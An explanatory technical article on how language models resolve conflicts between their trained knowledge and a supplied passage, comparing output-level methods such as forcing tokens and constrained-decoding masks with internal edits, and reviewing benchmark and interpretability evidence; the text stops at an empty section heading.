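# Making a language model follow its context: forcing output tokens compared with editing hidden states

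## What happens when a model's memory and its context disagree?

A large language model can draw on two sources when it answers a question. Its *prior*, or parametric knowledge, is what it would answer from its trained weights alone. The *context* is the text in the prompt that the answer should be based on, such as a document retrieved by a search system. Usually the two agree, or the model has no relevant prior knowledge. When they support different answers, researchers call this a *knowledge conflict*.

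*CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026) illustrates the problem with a question about when Britain began the right-to-buy scheme, which lets council tenants buy their homes at a discount. The passage in the prompt correctly gives 1980, the year the Housing Act created the right, but language models tend to answer 1979. Much of their training text probably ties the policy to that year because Margaret Thatcher's government, which introduced the scheme, took office in May 1979.

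Such errors matter because developers often supply documents to correct or update what a model learned in training. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave the model LLaMA a text listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022 and asked how many times Argentina had won. LLaMA answered two, which was correct when its training data ended.

Researchers try to correct this in two ways while the model runs, without retraining it. One is to change the output, by forcing a particular word or changing the probabilities of words. The other is to edit the model's internal states to weaken whatever favours the remembered answer. Editing internal states requires full access to the model, which is one reason most of the experiments use open models, typically with about 7 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

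### From prompt to next token

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If z(t) is the logit of token t, its probability is

p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(v)),

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. Only differences between logits matter. Suppose that 1979 has a logit of 6 and 1980 a logit of 5. (The numbers are invented, and the example treats each year as one token, although many models split years into pieces.) Then 1979 is e¹, or about 2.7, times as probable as 1980. Adding 2 to the logit of 1980 exactly reverses the odds.

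*Decoding* is the step that picks a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The model then appends the chosen token to its input before predicting the next one.

Most current language models are *transformers*, which run a stack of layers before producing the logits. A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters has around thirty layers. At each token position, the model keeps a *hidden state*, a vector of several thousand numbers. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it to the vector, and the running total is called the *residual stream*.

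A layer makes two additions. The first comes from *attention*, which brings in information from other positions in the text. Attention is how the "1980" in the passage can influence the position where the answer is about to appear. The second comes from the *feed-forward layer* (FFN), which processes one position at a time and which many researchers regard as the main store of factual memory. Ma and colleagues write the update at layer l as

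h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + u(l),

where h is the hidden state, a the output of attention and u the output of the feed-forward layer. After the last layer the model normalises the hidden state, which rescales it, and then *unembeds* it. Every token in the vocabulary has its own unembedding vector, and the inner product of that vector with the normalised hidden state is the token's logit. In outline:

```
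passage and question
  → embedding (a starting vector for each token)
  → layer 1:     add attention output, add feed-forward output
  → layer 2:     add attention output, add feed-forward output
  → ...
  → last layer:  add attention output, add feed-forward output
  → normalise → unembed → logits → softmax → next token
```

Since the final hidden state is a sum, the logit of a token is approximately a sum too. If w(t) is the unembedding vector of token t, then

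z(t) ≈ w(t)·h(0) + Σ w(t)·a(l) + Σ w(t)·u(l),

with both sums running over the layers. The formula is approximate because it treats normalisation as a linear operation, which it is not. Each term measures how far one component raises or lowers the token directly. In the right-to-buy case, some attention outputs might raise 1980 while some feed-forward outputs raise 1979 or lower 1980, and the totals decide which year the model prints. Which components actually do this is the subject of the next section.

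### Overriding and suppressing

There are two quite different ways to get 1980 out of a model whose logits favour 1979.

*Overriding* the prior means imposing a different answer at the output. The most direct way is *forcing*, or direct decoding, in which a program outside the model selects 1980 and emits it regardless of the model's distribution. This does not change the computation that produced the logits, so the hidden state at that position still yields a higher logit for 1979 than for 1980.

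*Suppressing* the prior means weakening its signal inside the model and letting the rest of its computation determine the output. In the invented example, the logit of 5 for 1980 might already include a contribution of −2 from one feed-forward layer. Cancelling that contribution would raise the logit to 7, to the extent that the sum above holds, making it the higher of the two. The model could still print a third token if that token had a logit of 8, whereas forcing would prevent this. Ma and colleagues describe their edit in these terms, as "disinhibition rather than injection".

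Many methods fall between overriding and suppressing, partly because where a method acts does not determine how it acts. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, sort decoding-time methods by where they act. *Contrastive decoding* reweights the output by comparing the model's predictions with and without the context, and *hidden-state intervention* modifies intermediate representations or attention patterns. Yet the contrastive method of Shi and colleagues, which changes only the logits, is closer to suppression than to forcing. It lowers each token's score in proportion to how strongly the model would favour that token without the passage. Conversely, Ma and colleagues observe that their internal edit degenerates into a form of direct decoding at an extreme strength. It seems more accurate to treat overriding and suppressing as two ends of a range, along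 which a method moves as the strength of its correction changes.

### How often the remembered answer prevails

Estimates of how common the problem is differ enormously, and most of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up the conflict.

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard experiment on this subject. The researchers took questions with supporting passages, replaced the answer in each passage with a different name, and recorded the model's answer. For example, they altered a passage to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan, then asked whom the country fought in the First World War. The model answered Germany. They mainly tested versions of T5, a text-to-text model they had fine-tuned for question answering, and counted only questions that the model got right with the original passage.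 A model trained on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. A model trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories, did so up to 75% of the time.

Larger models more often gave the original answer instead of the one substituted into the passage. On questions from the training set, or with answers that appeared in it, the original's share of these two answers rose from under 15% to at least 50% as models grew to 11 billion parameters. Longpre and colleagues reduced this share from 29.5% to 2.6% on the training questions by adding altered passages to the training data.

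Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the altered passages were themselves part of the cause. Replace "Washington D.C." with "London" in a sentence about the capital of the United States, and the sentence still mentions the USA and the Washington Monument. Everything around the new name points back to the old one. So they first recorded what each of eight models answered unaided, and then had ChatGPT write a fluent passage in support of a different answer. When the models saw only passages of this kind, they kept the remembered answer on between 1.7% and 15.8% of questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, places and works. ChatGPT kept it on 3.7%. (These percentages leave out the occasions when a model chose "uncertain".)

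The result changed when the prompt also contained a passage supporting the remembered answer. With one passage on each side, ChatGPT kept that answer on 43% of the PopQA questions and GPT-4 on 65%. A model that follows a single conflicting document can therefore still give its remembered answer when another passage supports that answer.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, condenses the two earlier studies into two figures, with models keeping about 47% of remembered answers after a swap but following about 96% of fluent counter-evidence. The original papers give ranges that depend on the model and the dataset, so the two figures are best taken as shorthand for a real contrast. Jeripity Venkata argues that much of the disagreement in the literature comes from comparing different situations, and tested this in May 2026 with 450 PopQA questions, divided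 equally into obscure, middling and well-known subjects by Wikipedia page views. The contradicting "document" was one plain sentence with a wrong name in it, of the form "The director of this film is that person".

Five models answered questions under three conditions. In the first, the sentence preceded the question. In the second, the model had already answered the question in an earlier turn and then received the sentence as a new source that disagreed. In the third, which used 100 questions, the instruction told the model to rely either only on the document or only on its own knowledge.

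| Model | Follows the sentence when it stands alone | After the model has given its own answer | When told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

When given only the sentence, the three closed commercial models almost always followed it. When they had already committed to an answer, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the sentence about 85% of the time, while Gemini's rate barely changed. The drop was largest for facts the models were likely to know well. Claude followed the sentence for 95.3% of the obscure subjects but only 71.7% of the famous ones. DeepSeek followed it 53.4% of the time after committing to an answer, but it didn't always keep its own answer in the remaining cases,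 because about a quarter of all its replies in that condition matched neither answer.

The drop appeared only when the earlier answer was in the conversation as the model's own turn. When the prompt only told GPT-5.5 that it had previously given a certain answer, it still followed the sentence 98.2% of the time. When told to use only the document, all five models did so almost every time.

The problem may persist despite the results in the first column. A single blunt sentence next to the question is about the easiest context for a model to follow, whereas retrieved documents are longer and less direct. The questions are also disproportionately about directors, authors and genres.

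Open models, on which researchers can test internal edits, are also very sensitive to wording. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 of them, from 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Across six kinds of fact, the models gave the remembered answer 24% of the time on average, but the rate was 7% for company headquarters and 58% for official languages. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, though model families differed widely. Replacing the bare statement with a coherent passage made the context's answer more probable in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points. The phrasing of the question had a greater effect than any of these factors. For Qwen3-14B, replacing the question-and-answer format with an opening like "Of course, the capital of Poland is" shifted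 the rate of remembered answers by 95 points.

A model does not answer from memory instead of its context at a fixed rate. The reported rate depends on the model, the kind of fact, the kind of passage and the prompt, so evidence that a method improves it applies mainly to the conditions tested.

### The NQ-Swap test

Much of the evidence on correcting these errors rests on one test, NQ-Swap, which comes from the work of Longpre and colleagues. Its raw material is Natural Questions, where each question comes with a passage that contains the answer. The construction has four steps:

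1. Software finds the questions whose answer is a person, a date, a number, an organisation or a location, and discards the rest.
2. For each question it draws a replacement at random from the other answers in the dataset, keeping to the same one of these five types, so that a date replaces a date and a location some other location, though not necessarily a country a country.
3. It replaces every mention of the original answer in the passage.
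4. The replacement becomes the correct answer.

The usual score is *exact match* (EM), the percentage of responses that match the reference answer. On NQ-Swap, a response is counted as correct if it agrees with the passage, which is usually false, so a model that answers "Germany" to the question about the First World War is marked wrong. This reasonably measures whether a model follows its context, but it cannot detect when a method follows a context it should have resisted.

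The altered passages are also imperfect. Longpre and colleagues had people grade 80 to 100 examples of each type of substitution. For the same-type replacements described above, graders found 84% of the new passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. They picked out the intended answer in 82% of the new passages, compared with 91% of the originals. So some items have no clear right answer even for a careful human reader, and the Washington Monument problem that Xie and colleagues identified applies to many others.

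Another problem, which Jiang and colleagues point out, is that NQ-Swap labels every item a conflict without checking what the model would answer on its own. A model that never learned the original answer has no remembered answer that could conflict with the context. Fouilhé and colleagues saw this in several of their smaller models, which almost never named a book's author from memory when the prompt contradicted it, because they could not name the author without the contradiction either.

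Unaided scores on the test have risen a lot. In 2023, Shi and colleagues recorded 9.6 for the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA. Ma and colleagues, using smaller models, recorded 44.5 for Mistral-7B, 49.3 for LLaMA2-13B-chat, 60.7 for LLaMA3-8B-instruct and 70.5 for Qwen2.5-7B-instruct.

These scores can be compared with those on Natural Questions with the passages left intact, where the passage and a correct memory give the same answer. LLaMA-30B scored 23.8 there, more than twice its score under the swap. The four models that Ma and colleagues tested scored 46.3, 44.2, 68.7 and 69.5, in the same order as before. Of these, only LLaMA3-8B scored much lower under the swap, by about 8 points, and two of the others scored slightly higher. The two sets contain different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many of these models' errors on NQ-Swap are failures to find or format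 the answer that would have occurred without any conflict. A method that raises the NQ-Swap score may be weakening the prior, or it may simply be making the model better at extracting answers from a passage.

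## Where inside the model does the remembered answer win?

Anyone who wants to edit a model's internal states has to know, or guess, which components shift the model from the answer in the passage back to the remembered one. Researchers disagree about whether feed-forward layers or attention are mainly responsible, and whether the outcome depends on early or late layers.

### Reading an unfinished prediction

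Much of the evidence comes from the *logit lens*. A model normally normalises and unembeds its hidden state only once, after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same two operations after an earlier layer l:

lens(l) = W · norm(h(l)),

where W is the matrix of all the unembedding vectors. This gives a logit for every token at every layer, so a researcher could check whether 1980 ranked above 1979 after layer 15 and below it after layer 25. As Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out, using the lens is equivalent to setting the contributions of all later layers to zero. The reading is what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

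The lens assumes that intermediate hidden states represent tokens in the same way as the final one, although the model was never trained to produce output from them. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) lists this assumption as the lens's main limitation, and Belrose and colleagues found that it often fails. For BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the last token the model had read. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens favoured some words over others whatever the text, with a bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model differ from those of its 12-billion-parameter relative by only 0.0068 bits. Belrose and colleagues' *tuned lens* learns a separate correction for each layer and gives much more reliable readings, but the studies of knowledge conflict below mostly use the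 plain version.

Even when its reading is accurate, the lens shows only what information a hidden state contains, as *PatchLens* (2026) explains, not what the model uses or will output. Later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and the model may use information that never appears as a top-ranked token.

### Right answers that rank first and then lose

Ma and colleagues used the lens to follow the correct answer's rank through the layers in 500 cases of knowledge conflict from the Natural Questions training set. In 282 cases (56%), the correct answer ranked first at some layer but was not the final prediction. In 154 of these, it ranked first in the intermediate layers and lost that rank later. In the other 128, it stayed first until the last layer. They call this *parametric suppression*, meaning that the prior pushes down the context's answer. They do not name the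 model in describing this count, but their experiments use models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

If they are right, the model has already found the answer in these cases, and an edit only has to preserve it. The 128 last-layer cases are the most striking, because the reading just before the last layer is what the model would output without that layer. But Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of hidden states often change sharply at the final layer, so skipping it would probably change many predictions unrelated to memory.

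Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some changes in rank may reflect legitimate reasoning. A model choosing between several names in a passage might rank each of them first at some point, and sometimes drop the correct one. Ma and colleagues do not report how often wrong names from the same passage also reach first place and then fall, which would help test this explanation. They also do not report how often the winning token was the remembered answer, and this is unclear even in their own example. When asked how many episodes there were in season 5 of *The Curse of Oak Island*, the model favoured the reference answer, 111, in its intermediate layers but printed 5. It might have remembered 5 or copied the season number from the question.

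The correct answer can also disappear in the late layers when the context doesn't conflict with the model's memory. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the lens to trace where models lose the right answer when counting characters, a task with no retrieved passage.

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes the lens's failure at middle layers as well documented, which could affect the 154 earlier losses. But a bad reading is more likely to hide the correct answer than to rank it first among tens of thousands of tokens by accident. The count is therefore decent evidence that the correct answer is often present inside a model that gets the question wrong, though much weaker evidence that memory removes it.

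### Feed-forward layers or attention heads?

Ma and colleagues argue that attention brings evidence from the passage into the hidden state, but that certain deep feed-forward layers then overwrite it with a memorised fact.

They check this against *causal tracing*, which adds noise to the subject of the question, restores the original hidden state at one layer, and measures how the probability of the answer changes. They report that their own way of finding harmful layers recovers over 70% of the layers where this restoration makes the correct answer less probable. This is only modest support, because flagging 70% of all layers at random would recover about as many. The restoration also covers the whole hidden state at the subject's position, so it does not single out the feed-forward layers.

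Sun, Zang and colleagues had earlier reached a similar conclusion about Llama2-7B-chat in *ReDeEP* (2024). They studied answers that the model based on retrieved documents and that human annotators had marked as faithful or unfaithful to those documents. They treated the difference between the lens readings just before and just after each feed-forward layer as the amount of parametric knowledge the layer had added. The later layers added more when the answer was unfaithful. For 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads, faithful answers were closer in meaning than unfaithful ones to the parts of the document the head attended to.

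To test for causation, Sun and colleagues amplified the suspect feed-forward layers while the model processed faithful answers. This made the answers less probable, and by more than amplifying other feed-forward layers did, but it doesn't establish that the suspect layers caused the original errors. Their measure also counts any change in the lens reading as parametric knowledge, whatever the layer contributed. Jeripity Venkata still relied on this account in May 2026 to explain why context and memory interfere.

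Another account places the decision in the attention layers. Each attention layer has several *heads*, which process the earlier text separately and add their results together. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, prompts that stated a false capital and then asked for the capital. They set the outputs of a few neighbouring layers to zero and measured the effect on the prediction. Removing early feed-forward layers had a large effect, but removing late ones had little or none. At the position just before the answer, the middle and late attention layers mattered most.

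Jin and colleagues explain the conflict in three stages. Suppose the prompt says that the capital of France is Rome, then asks for the capital of France. Early feed-forward layers add facts about France, including its capital, to the hidden state at the word "France". Attention then passes information about what is being asked to the position where the answer is about to appear. Finally, some attention heads, which they call *memory heads*, fetch "Paris" from the hidden state at "France", while others, called *context heads*, fetch "Rome" from the false statement. They place the conflict at the point where the outputs of these heads combine.

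This is hard to reconcile with the idea that late feed-forward layers overwrite the context. If they did so in GPT-2 XL, removing them should have changed the prediction. However, GPT-2 XL is a small model reading single sentences, while Sun and colleagues studied a larger chat model writing full responses, so each account may be correct in its own setting. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) also criticises the method of Jin and colleagues for examining each head without considering how heads interact.

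It is also unclear whether memory heads do much to recall facts. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In GPT-2 small, attention contributed more than the feed-forward layers to the choice between "Google" and "Apple". The heads that favoured "Apple" mainly lowered the logit of "Google" rather than raising that of "Apple".

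In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) reproduced most of these results in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, then tried prompts in which the first statement was true. The same heads also suppressed the true answer. They seem to discourage the model from repeating words from the prompt, whether or not those words are correct. Such heads help the remembered answer win without supplying it. They might also explain some of the late losses Ma and colleagues counted, since the correct answer there is usually a word in the passage.

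The most detailed causal evidence points to an earlier stage. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) studied models that accept both text and images, and its causal experiments used models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each prompt included a written statement that contradicted a known fact about a person, building or artwork, followed by a question that identified the subject by name or by picture. Models gave the remembered answer more often when the question used a picture, although the gap varied a lot. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the remembered answer 83% of the time for pictures and 2% for names.

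To find out why, Paraselli and colleagues stopped the tokens of the subject's name from attending to the contradicting statement. The models shifted strongly towards the remembered answer. When the researchers also restored the feed-forward outputs from an unmodified run at those tokens, most of the shift disappeared. So the context seems to override the remembered answer partly by weakening factual recall in the feed-forward layers at the subject's name. When the subject is shown in a picture, the model identifies it too late for this to happen. Removing early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the picture's tokens moved the models back towards the context.

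These results support Ma and colleagues' view that the remembered answer comes from feed-forward layers. Unlike their account, the results indicate that the recall happens at the subject, in early to middle layers, well before the position where the model writes its answer.

### Heads that carry both signals

Dividing heads into memory heads and context heads makes sense only if each head keeps the same role across prompts. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested this with questions about capitals, mainly on Gemma-2b, a model of about 2 billion parameters. They compared a *substitution conflict*, in which one sentence names the wrong city, with a *coherent conflict*, in which a whole paragraph supports the wrong city. They found the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context's answer in substitution conflicts, then removed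 the same four heads in coherent conflicts.

| Head removed | Change in probability of the context's answer, substitution conflict | Same, coherent conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four heads suppressed the context's answer in the substitution conflict but supported it in the coherent conflict. Li and colleagues call this a *superposition* of contextual information and parametric memory, meaning that the same head contributes to both and the balance depends on the input it receives from earlier layers.

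The effects of removing whole modules were no more consistent. Li and colleagues removed the attention or feed-forward module from each of the model's 26 layers in turn. Only six attention modules and one feed-forward module made the remembered answer more probable when removed, both in the two kinds of conflict and without conflict. Part of this inconsistency may come from different starting probabilities. In coherent conflicts, the remembered answer started at only 0.03, so almost any disruption was more likely to raise its probability than lower it.

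Removing many heads together could also work less well than removing a few. In the coherent conflicts, removing the single best head raised the probability of the remembered answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing ten raised it only to 0.14. Removing an early head changes the input to later heads, which can change what they do.

Li and colleagues show how this could arise with a mathematical model of two layers, each with one head. The model has two tasks. One is to recall the stored answer for a subject, and the other is to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of a trigger word. The second-layer head can do both. When a prompt calls for both at once, the remembered answer wins if

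exp(C₂) · C₄ > exp(C₁) · C₃.

C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the head attends to the context's token and to the subject, while C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it promotes the copied token and the stored answer. The exponentials come from the softmax inside attention. Copying also needs the first-layer head, which marks the token that came after the trigger. Removing that head switches the second one from copying to recall. Someone who labelled both as context heads and removed both to bring out the remembered answer would therefore also remove the head that can recall it.

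The model is far simpler than a real transformer, but it explains why a label based on one kind of prompt may not apply to another. It also suggests that memory and context can conflict without having separate components, since ordinary training on both tasks can put them in the same weights.

### When the context wins

Ma and colleagues looked at cases where the model doesn't give the context's answer. In *Simulated Adoption*, Zhang and Lin (2026) examined cases where it does, using three models, Qwen-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. They took 300 questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two broad tests of academic knowledge, and added contexts that presented a wrong answer as a new discovery or as the preferred answer, for a total of 1,500 trials. They kept only the cases where a model answered correctly without the context and switched to the wrong answer with it.

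Zhang and Lin wanted to know whether the misleading context shrinks the remembered signal or turns the hidden state away from it. Normalisation rescales the hidden state before the model computes the logits, so shrinking the whole state would have no effect, and its direction has to change. They recorded the hidden state at the last token with and without the context, and took the difference as the context's effect. They then measured the length of the original hidden state divided by the length of the new one, and the cosine between the context's effect and the unembedding vector of the correct answer. A cosine of −1 would mean that the effect pointed directly away from that vector, and 0 that it was perpendicular to it.

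| Model | Original length ÷ new length | Cosine with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | about 1.01 | −0.115 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.978 | −0.060 |
| GLM-4-9B | about 1.06 | −0.146 |

The lengths barely changed, and the cosines were close to 0. Zhang and Lin conclude that the context rotates the hidden state away from the remembered answer without erasing that answer. On this view, the model adopts the new claim only superficially and might return to its remembered answer if the context changed slightly.

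The measurements do not fully support that conclusion, because the length measured is that of the entire hidden state, which contains much besides the remembered answer. The logit of the correct answer also fell steeply, mostly in the last fifth of the layers and often to around zero or below. If the total length stays about the same while the logit falls this much, the part of the hidden state pointing along that answer's unembedding vector must have shrunk. The remembered fact may well survive elsewhere in the network, but a measurement at the final position cannot show that.

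The cosines, which range from −0.06 to −0.15, indicate a small but real push against the correct answer, since two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. A value near −1 was unlikely because adding a context changes much more about a hidden state than one token's score. Zhang and Lin also report that the cosine accounts for 90% of the variation in the logit's fall in Qwen and 87% in GLM. But their approximation makes the fall proportional to this cosine, so a close relationship is expected.

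A narrower finding still holds. When a context wins, most of its effect on the final hidden state does not directly oppose the remembered answer. This is compatible with the late losses Ma and colleagues counted, because they selected cases where the context lost. It is harder to reconcile with Paraselli and colleagues, who found that a winning context weakens the model's recall of the fact itself.

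### What removing a signal should do

If late feed-forward layers overwrite the context's answer, cancelling the harmful part of their output should restore that answer and change little when memory and context agree. Ma and colleagues base their proposed edit on this expectation. If attention heads determine the answer instead, removing memory heads should work better. But if those heads suppress copying in general, removing them should make the model repeat false contexts as readily as true ones. This would not show up on NQ-Swap, where the passage's answer is always scored as correct.

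Superposition implies that an edit tuned on one kind of conflict may fail or backfire on another, and that adding more edits may make things worse. If the outcome depends on recall at the subject's name, an edit at the answer position comes too late to change what the model recalled, though it could still change which token the model outputs. If Zhang and Lin are right that the remembered answer can remain intact when the model follows the context, there may be no need to remove it, and strengthening the context's answer enough should suffice.

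If an edit raises a token's logit enough, that token will rank first, whatever had kept it from doing so. An edit that raises the logit of the context's answer can therefore succeed without confirming any of these accounts.

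## How do methods that act on the output work?

Output-level methods change how the next token is chosen from the logits the model has computed. They work the same way whether feed-forward layers or attention heads produced the remembered answer. The methods differ in how much choice they leave the model. Forcing leaves none, a mask limits the model to permitted tokens, and a bias or a contrast shifts the probabilities without ruling any token out.

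### Forcing a token

Forcing a model to output a given token is easy, and the model continues as if it had generated the token itself. Deciding which token to force is harder, because a deployed system doesn't have the reference answer that a researcher has in a test. It has to work out the token from the passage or from the model's behaviour.

The direct decoding method that Ma and colleagues tested runs the model twice at each step, once with the full prompt and once with only the instruction. It applies the logit lens to the last several layers of both runs and scores each token by how much the full prompt raises its log-probability. It then adds a second score to the best candidates, based on how strongly the final layer attends to places in the context where each one occurs. The token with the highest total becomes the target, and the method outputs it.

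Choosing one token at a time is fragile because most names and many numbers span several tokens. When the question was who sang "Suddenly" with Olivia Newton-John, direct decoding produced "Ciff Richard", probably because the procedure picked a wrong piece of "Cliff" at one step and could not correct it later. Years cause a different problem because some models write numbers digit by digit. The years 1979 and 1980 then start with the same two tokens, so forcing a "1" doesn't help choose between them. Forcing an "8" as the third digit rules out 1979, but the model could still write 1983 instead of 1980.

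Forcing part of a word can also give the model a sequence of tokens that almost never occurred in its training text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, gave a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters the text "natural language processin". The model assigned "g" a probability of only 0.002. Its tokeniser turns "processing" into a single token, so in the training text the tokens "process" and "in" indicated that the word was not "processing". In their main experiment, models had to repeat a sentence after being given its opening words. When those words ended partway through a token, accuracy fell by 60% to 95%, and larger models did no better.

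Some models handle unusual token splits much better than others. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports how accuracy changes when a model reads text split into tokens at random instead of in the usual way. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, accuracy fell by 1 point for Qwen-2.5-7B, 10 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 points for OLMo-2-7B. This study varied the text that the model reads, not its output, but a forced token becomes part of that text one step later.

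### Allowing only certain tokens

A mask is less drastic. At each step a program lists the permitted tokens, sets the logits of all others to minus infinity, and lets softmax share out the probability among those that remain. If A is the permitted set, the new probability of a token t in A is

q(t) = p(t) / m, where m = Σ p(v) over all v in A,

and every other token gets zero. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call m the *feasible mass*. They show that the mask moves the distribution by exactly log(1/m), measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Forcing is the case where A has one member. Forcing a token that had a probability of 0.40 costs about 0.9 on this scale, and forcing one that had 0.001 costs about 6.9.

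Developers mostly use masks to guarantee a format, such as valid program code or JSON data. A parser tracks the text so far and permits only tokens that could still lead to a valid result. Commercial services, including OpenAI's, rely on this technique (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*). To make a model follow a passage, developers could instead permit only the names and dates in it as answers.

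Masks avoid some of the problems with words that are split into several tokens, because the model chooses the tokens. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) compares a mask that permits any way of splitting the allowed answers into tokens with one that permits only the usual way. Qwen3-8B produced identical tokens under both masks in all 400 samples.

### Why a mask distorts whole answers

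The mask guarantees a permitted answer, but not the permitted answer to which the model gives the highest probability. Suppose a passage mentions only two countries, France and New Zealand, and a mask restricts the answer to these. Without the mask, the model would answer "New York" with probability 0.59, "France" with 0.30, "New Zealand" with 0.01 and something else with 0.10. (These numbers are invented, and each word counts as one token.) France is therefore 30 times as likely as New Zealand.

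At the first step, however, "New" has a probability of 0.60, almost all of it from New York. The mask permits "New" because New Zealand is a permitted answer. After renormalising, "New" has a probability of 2/3 and "France" 1/3. If the model writes "New", the mask then blocks "York" and leaves only "Zealand". The model therefore answers "New Zealand" two times out of three, although its original probabilities for the two permitted answers would give "New Zealand" only 1 time in 31. Greedy decoding would give "New Zealand" every time.

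To avoid this, the decoder would have to weight each token by the chance of a valid ending. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states the exact rule. If h is the probability that the unconstrained model would go on to finish with a permitted answer, then

p(t | valid answer) = p(t) · h(text so far + t) / h(text so far).

In the example, h is 1 after "France" but only 1/60 after "New". Masking treats both as 1 because it checks only whether a valid ending exists. *AdapTrack* (2025) derives the same distortion from renormalisation. Each step divides the probabilities of the allowed tokens by their total, called the feasible mass. Two valid answers that pass through different steps are divided by different amounts, which changes their relative probabilities. The probability of "New Zealand" rises because the feasible mass at its second step is tiny.

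Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) formalized the problem in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that permits only 00000 or any five binary digits that start with 1. The share ending in 1 fell to 30%, because a model that starts with 0 must then produce 00000. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the same grammar in *The Parser Already Knows*, with a model that picks digits at random. Each of the 17 permitted strings should have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

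Park and colleagues proposed an algorithm, ASAp, that samples repeatedly and after each sample lowers its estimate of h wherever the model would have left the grammar. It converges on the correct distribution, but it can take thousands of samples to begin converging, according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025). Researchers in 2026 have mostly looked for ways to estimate h with less computation. Özgü and colleagues train a small model to predict h from the state of the parser and the candidate token, using 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar. Their method's distribution was four to five times closer to the correct one than masking's, and the method took at most 1.25 times as long. Its distribution was also about ten times closer than ASAp's, which implies that ASAp did worse than the masking it is meant to correct, perhaps because it had too few samples.

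Dang and colleagues improve a method that builds many partial answers in parallel, reweighting them as it goes and copying the promising ones. They also point out that an ordinary mask can fail because a model may keep opening brackets, each one valid, until it runs out of space to close them. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask unchanged and trains the model to produce good answers under it.

A mask can change the content of an answer as well as its format. Reddy and colleagues asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and to reply with a JSON object containing only the answer. Under the mask it gave 27, which is the value of 2x − 1 rather than x. When the model wrote an unconstrained draft before the mask was applied, it gave the correct answer, 14. Across six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and four sets of reasoning problems, drafting first raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%.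 They attribute the gain to a higher feasible mass, because the draft makes the required format more probable. Some of the gain probably comes from letting the model work out the answer before formatting it.

A mask can also help. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that a mask built from a complete grammar made two of three models significantly more accurate and made no difference for the third, which was the largest. But a grammar that left out features of the programming language could reduce the share of working outputs by up to 97%.

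### Restricting the answer to the passage

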